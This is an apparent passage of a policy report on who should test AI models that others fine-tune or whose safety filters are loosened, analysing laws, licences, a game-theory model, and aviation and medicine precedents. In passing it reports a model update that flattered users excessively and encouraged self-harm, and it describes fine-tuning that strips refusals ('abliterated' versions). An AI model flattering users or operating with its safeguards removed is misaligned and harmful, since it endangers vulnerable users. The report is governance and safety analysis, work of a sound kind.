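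Colorado's 2024 AI act concerned discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. It defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Anyone who made such a change counted as a developer, and the deployer had to complete an impact assessment within 90 days. The definition did not mention compute, so a small fine-tune or a new filter threshold could have qualified.

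Colorado's definition is weak because a modifier may need to test a change to find out whether it creates the risk that triggers the duty. Lawmakers postponed the act from February to June 2026 and continued to debate replacing it, so the 2024 wording is not a reliable guide to a modifier's current duties.

### Licences and contracts

Many modifiers whom these laws leave out are still bound by private terms, but the most common terms include little about testing. Under the Apache 2.0 licence, which covers many open-weight models, anyone who distributes a modified version must keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. The licence offers no warranty and does not require an evaluation. A hospital using the model might learn from the notice that someone had altered the weights, but not whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

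Meta's Llama licences contain more conditions. A modifier that distributes a derivative of Llama 3.1 has to put "Llama" at the start of its name, pass on the licence and follow Meta's acceptable use policy. The policy forbids various harmful uses and requires modifiers to tell users about any known dangers of their system. A modifier that never tests its model may have no known dangers to disclose. The policy for Llama 3.2 also prohibits deliberately removing safety measures. This prohibition seems to rule out "abliterated" versions, but it does not cover refusals that disappear by accident.

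An upstream developer could write a licence that required every modifier to run a safety test, but it might then lose the AI Act's open-source exemption. To qualify, a licence has to let anyone modify the model without payment or other restrictions. The European Commission allows proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, but a compulsory test before any modification might not count as one, because it would be a condition on changing the model rather than using it. The developer of a model with systemic risk would have less to lose, since it cannot claim the exemption anyway.

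Companies that offer models through an interface have more control. Their terms typically forbid customers from bypassing safeguards and make customers responsible for checking that the outputs suit their purpose. The companies can enforce these terms by closing accounts. But a general duty to check outputs does not require customers to compare the fine-tuned model with the original or to test it with the filter off.

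A contract for a particular system can be much more specific. The hospital group could require the medical-software firm to supply before-and-after results, announce every new version, and retest whenever the adapter or the threshold changes. The firm could forbid the group from raising the threshold without the firm's consent. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will make part of this compulsory by requiring component suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. The contract would bind only the firm and the group. If the group passed the assistant on to a chain of clinics without equivalent terms, the clinics' technicians could change the threshold without breaking any contract with the firm.

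## How should evaluation duties be divided along the supply chain?

Few laws require modifiers to test what they change. Contracts can require testing, but they bind only the companies that sign them. Proposals differ on who should do the testing. Some would make the modifier run and pay for the tests, some would rely on the upstream developer, and others would rely mostly on voluntary guidance and the courts.

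### Three options for governments

Williams and colleagues compare these options in detail. If governments regulated modifiers directly, a modifier might have to register with an authority, update the original model's documentation, test its own version, repair weakened safeguards and report incidents. Regulators could then act against whoever made a dangerous change, and well-meaning firms would know what was expected of them. Even a registration requirement alone would let regulators see who is modifying which models.

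The drawback is the number of companies involved. Williams and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by late that year. Compliance would be disproportionately expensive for small firms. If thousands of modifiers had to write safety cases, regulators would have less time to read each one, and there might not be enough experts to write good ones.

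Regulating upstream developers involves far fewer companies, most of them well funded. Governments could require them to test how modifications affect risk, vet customers, watch for dangerous fine-tuning, and block or check any fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10% of the original training compute. But a developer that has published its model's weights cannot monitor or block fine-tuning of them. Regulators would also have no direct power over the modifier, and an upstream company might move risky fine-tuning into a subsidiary to escape the rules. Overly cautious developers could ban useful modifications or store customers' conversations for long periods.

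Governments could also rely on existing tort law instead of passing new rules. Tort law makes people who carelessly cause harm compensate the victims, and courts can apply it to risks that no legislator foresaw. But a victim would have to prove that a developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, even though the developer would hold most of the evidence. Legislators could help by having courts presume that the developer was responsible unless it showed otherwise. Courts might also use non-binding official guidance to decide what reasonable care means.

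| Option | Who tests what | Who supplies information | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate modifiers | The modifier tests its own version | The upstream developer documents the original, and the modifier updates the documents | The modifier |
| Regulate upstream developers | The upstream developer tests the original and likely modifications | The upstream developer tells modifiers which changes are safe | The upstream developer |
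| Tort law and guidance | Anyone who follows the guidance or fears a lawsuit | Anyone who follows the guidance, or a company that a court orders to disclose | The injured person, until a court awards compensation |

The company that first pays for an evaluation may be able to pass the cost on. An upstream developer that sells access to its model can do this by raising prices, but one that gives its weights away has no customers to charge.

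Williams and colleagues would combine the options in stages. Governments would publish guidance now and include modification risks in any rules for upstream developers, then regulate some modifiers later if harm from modified models shows a need. Williams and colleagues are cautious partly because they found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modifier had caused concrete harm, though they suggest that the connection is hard to prove. Image models have a worse record. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A duty to test would do little to stop people who modify a model for that purpose.

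### Which modifiers to cover

To keep any later rules narrow, Williams and colleagues propose three questions:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Has the modifier intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way? If so, it is covered.
3. If not, does the modifier have other reasons to believe that its change could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, it is also covered.

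For the third question, regulators could list warning signs, such as an explicit warning from the upstream developer, a large gain in ability on tasks from high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. A covered modifier would have to register and show either that its change did not raise risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the risk, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting who can use the model.

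The medical-software firm would probably be excluded at the first question, because a regime aimed at the most powerful models is unlikely to cover one with 8 billion weights. If the law did cover the model and the regulator considered the higher filter threshold a significant change, the firm would be responsible for it, because it raised the threshold deliberately. In this respect the test is much better than the EU's one-third rule, which does not cover filter changes.

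The adapter is harder to classify. The firm didn't mean to weaken the model's refusals and won't know it did unless it tests. If it tests and finds a large drop, it has reason to believe the risk has risen, and it takes on duties that a competitor that doesn't test avoids. A regulator could reply that published research on fine-tuning gives every modifier reason to expect some loss, but that would extend the duties to almost everyone who modifies a regulated model. Requiring a short before-and-after test from anyone who fine-tunes such a model would remove the incentive to avoid testing.

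The compute criterion would not cover the firm's fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues suggest setting it high at first, for example at 10% of the threshold that brings an original model under regulation. If that threshold were 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for modifiers would be 10²⁴, about two million times the compute the firm used.

### Staying within the original safety case

Williams and colleagues suggest that a covered modifier could sometimes avoid building a new safety case by showing that the modified model stays within the upstream developer's. They also want upstream developers to leave "buffers", or safety margins, for the modifications they expect.

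In practice, the modifier would go through the claims in the original safety case and check each one. In this invented example, the publisher of the medical-software firm's model has written such a case and tested some margins:

| Publisher's claim | Margin the publisher tested | The firm's version |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 98% of a set of harmful requests | Still acceptable at 93% | 94%, apparently within the margin |
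| The filter blocks text that scores above 0.5 | Still acceptable at 0.7 | 0.8, outside the margin |
| The model can't give useful help with weapons | Still true after fine-tuning on five ordinary datasets | Probably within the margin, but the clinical notes are different data |

The firm can lower the threshold to 0.7 or produce its own evidence that 0.8 is safe with the adapted model. The refusal test used only 500 requests, so the true refusal rate could be below 93%. A larger test would settle whether it is. The firm does not need to hire weapons specialists to repeat the publisher's whole assessment.

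All this works only if the publisher has written a safety case and will share it. Williams and colleagues accept that governments may have to regulate upstream developers so that modifiers get the documents they need. The publisher must also state its margins as measured results. A margin such as "up to 10 million tokens of fine-tuning" would be of little use, because the amount of training poorly predicts the damage.

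### Roles for open models

The case for involving more parties is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody controls them centrally. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) is voluntary advice from a coalition that includes companies, universities and civil society groups. The coalition expanded it in 2024 to cover model adapters (its term for modifiers), hosting services and application developers. For many safety measures, the guidance names a primary actor that should lead and a secondary actor that should consider, adapt or support the measure.

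The upstream developer leads on safety and misuse evaluations, with support from adapters and application developers. It should also give them documentation and tools, such as Llama Guard, Meta's open-weight safety filter. Adapters and application developers lead on safeguards for particular uses, including filters, and should keep evaluating whether an adapted model's outputs are safe.

Under this division, the publisher would test the original model, and the medical-software firm would test its filter and its adapted model. This is sensible but loose, because the firm could follow the advice without comparing its version with the original.

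Partnership on AI also gives hosting services a role that Williams and colleagues leave for future research. A hosting service could check whether a model's documentation is complete and shows appropriate testing, either after a complaint or before the model goes online. These checks could make a big difference, since Han and Takahashi found few model cards with complete documentation. But Partnership on AI warns that review before upload would fit badly with developers' frequent small updates and might turn a neutral platform into a publisher. A service that reads only the documentation would also miss tests that someone ran badly or invented.

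### Upstream tests that anticipate modification

An upstream developer has to do its share of the testing before it publishes a model's weights, because it cannot recall them afterward. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testing then found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say had over 3 million downloads a month.

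Casper and colleagues therefore call for more research on tampering evaluations, in which testers fine-tune or otherwise alter a model and then measure what it will do. Partnership on AI likewise suggests that evaluators fine-tune a model to make it as willing as possible to misbehave. Casper and colleagues think that enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so these tests cannot certify that safeguards are permanent, but they can usefully measure how much effort it takes to undo them. For ordinary modifiers, the upstream developer could add a milder test that fine-tunes the model on everyday datasets.

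Upstream developers can also limit a model's dangerous knowledge before anyone modifies it. Casper and colleagues review experiments in which developers removed dangerous biology texts from the training data, which greatly reduced what the models knew about the subject. One team's filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Another attempt, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. Filtering seems to work better for technical knowledge than for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests.

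Evaluation duties could be divided by hazard, because few modifiers can assess weapons risks themselves. If the upstream developer has shown that the model lacks dangerous weapons knowledge, and that fine-tuning on ordinary data does not restore it, lost refusals matter much less for that hazard. For fraud, self-harm or drug misuse, almost any useful model will contain enough knowledge to cause harm, so somebody has to test the modified version's refusals.

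### How a rule on one company can lower safety

A duty on one company can also change how much the others do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, two of whom also worked on the survey of Hugging Face models, examine this with game theory. Their model has a generalist, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for one market. The game has four steps:

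1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the generalist, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The generalist chooses how much safety and performance to build in, or drops out.
3. The specialist sees this choice and adds safety, performance or both, or drops out.
4. The companies sell the product and share the revenue in a fixed proportion.

If either company drops out, both earn nothing. Safety and performance each bring in revenue, and each additional unit of either costs more than the last.

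The mechanism is easiest to see in an earlier version of the paper, in which Laufer and colleagues first analyse safety alone. Let β₀ be the safety that the generalist builds in and β₁ the safety of the finished product. If the companies share revenue equally and every other constant is 1, their profits are

generalist: ½β₁ − β₀²

specialist: ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Without a rule, the generalist and the specialist each add 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. Each stops there because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue.

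Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, which it already exceeds. The generalist can build in no safety at all and rely on the specialist to reach 0.4 alone, because the specialist earns a small profit by complying and nothing by dropping out. The generalist loses some revenue but saves its whole safety budget, and its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2. The product is now less safe than it was without the rule. Different floors give these results:

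| Rule | Generalist's safety | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A floor of 0.6 raises safety, but the specialist does nearly all the work and its profit disappears. With suitable floors on both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without rules. A promise alone would not achieve this, because the specialist would gain by stopping early once the generalist had invested, and the generalist knows this.

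When their model includes performance as well as safety, Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak minimum safety requirement on the specialist will backfire if both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. The proof assumes that costs rise with the square of investment. Letting the companies bargain over how to share the revenue did not prevent the effect.

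A "weak" floor here is one no higher than the safety level the companies would have reached anyway. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the research in July 2026. The headline of Yildirim's (2026) report on it, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is broader than the result, because in the model a floor on the generalist alone never backfires, however weak it is.

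### Assumptions behind the backfiring result

Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. Several of the model's assumptions fit some supply chains much better than others.

In the safety-only game, a rule on the specialist can do harm only if the generalist earns a share of the specialist's revenue, as a company does when it charges for access to its model. A publisher that gives its weights away earns nothing from the medical-software firm's sales. A generalist with no share would invest nothing in the game even without a rule, so a rule on the specialist could only help. Real publishers do test free models, presumably for reasons such as reputation that the game leaves out.

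A weak rule can reduce safety only if customers are also willing to pay more for a safer product. Doctors may well pay for fewer prescribing errors, but they have less reason to pay for protection against a stranger who misuses the assistant. If the market doesn't reward that kind of safety, developers won't be providing any for a weak rule to reduce.

The most serious mismatch between the game and practice is that the game's specialist can only add safety, while fine-tuning often removes it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and leave it for later work. If the specialist removed some of the safety the generalist had added, the generalist would have less reason to add it, with or without a rule. The current game doesn't show whether backfiring would then become more or less severe.

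Because the game treats safety as a single number, the specialist can make up for anything the generalist leaves out. In practice, the medical-software firm could not afford to replace a publisher's weapons tests. A real generalist also serves many fields, so it is unlikely to cut its safety work everywhere in response to a new rule in one field. The risk is greater if similar rules cover most of its customers. In an example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues find that setting the same safety floor for all three lowers safety in all three markets.

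The result is therefore a reason to check how upstream developers respond to rules for modifiers, but not a prediction that they will do less.

### Lessons from aircraft and medicines

Regulators in older industries already deal with companies that alter other companies' products. Williams and colleagues describe how aviation authorities in the United States and the EU do it. An aircraft needs a type certificate, which establishes that the design meets safety rules. A company that wants to alter a certified aircraft, for example by adding winglets to save fuel, must obtain a supplemental type certificate. It has to test and document how the change affects the whole aircraft, not just show that the new part is sound. Minor changes, which don't appreciably affect characteristics such as weight, balance or structural strength, get lighter treatment. A very extensive change may need a new type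 certificate.

European and British medicines regulators also grade changes by risk. A manufacturer can make a small change to its process and notify the regulator, but it needs approval before making a change that could affect the drug's safety, quality or effectiveness. A company that makes a generic copy has to show that the copy is equivalent to the original.

Both systems support the idea that whoever makes a change should produce evidence about the altered product, without repeating all the original work. The winglet rule is also a good reason to test the adapter and the loosened filter together. But differences in how software is modified make the grading much harder to copy.

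- An engineer can usually estimate from a part's weight and position whether it will affect an aircraft's balance. Nobody can reliably tell from a fine-tuning dataset how many refusals a model will lose, so a modifier has to run the test before it knows whether the change was minor.
- Supplemental certificates build on an approved original. Most foundation models have no equivalent approval, and a modifier may have no agreed standard to compare its version with.
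- People deliberately attack AI safeguards and share what works. A modified model can pass its tests and fail a month later without having changed.
- People publish far too many modified models for any authority to review each one as aviation regulators review a new winglet.

Software is also faster to test and withdraw than an aircraft wing. The medical-software firm can put the same thousands of questions to the old and new versions within hours, and it can withdraw a hosted version immediately. This makes quick comparative testing by the firms that modify components more realistic than approval in advance, at least for ordinary uses.

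The medicines model may suit filter changes better than fine-tuning, because a range of thresholds is easy to state. The firm could test thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8 and require a new test for anything higher. The hospital group could choose a threshold within the tested range and notify the firm.

Food law has a less demanding rule. Williams and colleagues point out that EU food businesses must be able to identify both the supplier of a product and the business they sold it to. If each modifier kept the same kind of records, an investigator could trace a faulty model back through its versions, and a publisher could warn the people who had built on it. The records would not show whether any version was safe.

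### Outside evaluators

The upstream developer and the modifier both have an interest in good results, which is one reason to bring in an outside evaluator. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

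Embedded evaluators could examine a developer's own modified versions. For example, an evaluator with access to both Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, could test how much of the difference in safety came from the filters. Embedded evaluators might also examine models that customers have fine-tuned on the developer's servers, if the agreed scope and the customers' contracts allow it. They cannot examine weights that somebody has downloaded and changed elsewhere. An evaluator embedded at the publisher of the model that the medical-software firm modified could test how well the original withstands fine-tuning, but would have to ask the firm for the adapter.

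Debate about US legislation also focuses on the largest developers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, list proposals for compulsory pre-release testing of advanced models, support for independent evaluations, and an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. They would prefer a new expert agency that could require safety testing and disclosure, and they expect rules for a few frontier companies to leave many problems unaddressed.

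The buyer of a modified model may be the best party to hire the evaluator. If the medical-software firm chooses and pays the evaluator, it can look for a lenient one. The hospital group has less to gain from leniency before it signs a contract, and several hospitals could share the cost. An evaluator that has tested the publisher's original model can use those results as the baseline for every adapter built on that model, as long as the test conditions stay the same.

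### The medical case under each division

The table applies the main divisions of duties to the medical-software firm. It assumes that the law covers the publisher's open-weight model and that everyone follows the proposal.

| Task | Rules on modifiers | Rules on upstream developers | Partnership on AI's roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test how well the original's refusals survive fine-tuning | Nobody | Publisher | Publisher |
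| Compare the adapted model with the original | Firm | Nobody, because the publisher doesn't have the adapter | Firm tests its own version, but need not compare |
| Test the adapted model with the 0.8 threshold | Firm | Nobody, though the publisher can state a safe range | Firm |
| Check for useful help with weapons | Firm, or the publisher's safety case if the firm stays within it | Publisher, for the original and likely modifications | Publisher, with the firm in support |
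| Document the system | Firm updates the publisher's documents | Publisher documents the original | Publisher and firm, with checks by the hub |
| Retest if the hospital group raises the threshold to 0.9 | Hospital group, as a new modifier | Nobody | Hospital group, if it counts as an application developer |
| Pay for the tests | Firm, and the hospital group for its own change | Publisher | Each party for its own tasks |

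If governments relied on tort law and guidance, nobody would have to do any of these tasks in advance. The firm might do several of them anyway to reduce its risk of losing a lawsuit.

Rules on upstream developers leave the most important gap, since nobody tests the system the doctors use. Rules on modifiers close this gap but require the firm to assess weapons risks it does not understand, unless the publisher has already assessed them. Combining the two would let the publisher handle severe hazards and test how well the model withstands fine-tuning, while the firm compares versions and tests the final combination. The hospital group would be responsible for its own changes. None of the proposals specifically requires anyone to count false blocks on doctors' questions, but the firm has a commercial reason to do so.

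### Cost, enforcement and shifted responsibility

Small firms would still object to the cost, and the strength of that objection depends on the duty. Most companies that can afford to fine-tune a model could also afford to send 500 harmful requests to two versions of it and have people check a sample of the answers. A full safety case for severe hazards would cost far more and might drive small firms out of the market. Regulators could limit even the cheaper test to widely used models, as measured by downloads. Because a few models account for nearly all downloads, this rule would exempt almost every hobbyist, but it would also miss a rarely downloaded model built to cause serious harm.

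An unenforced duty may be worse than a modest one that is enforced. Williams and colleagues warn that modifiers may ignore the rules if they lack the resources to comply or think they will not get caught. Regulators would struggle to find an anonymous modifier in another country or a filter change inside a private product. Careful firms would pay for tests that their careless competitors skipped. Hubs can check popular public models, and hosts can check what customers train on their servers. For a private product like the medical assistant, the hospital group has the most direct power because it can refuse to buy without before-and-after test results.

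Upstream developers could also use modifiers' duties to avoid their own. In the game, the generalist cuts its investment because the specialist must make up the difference. A publisher could get a similar result by stating in its safety case that any fine-tuning takes the model outside the tested conditions. Every modifier would then have to evaluate the model from scratch. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the publisher to test a few common kinds of fine-tuning before release and publish the results, including any safeguard failures.
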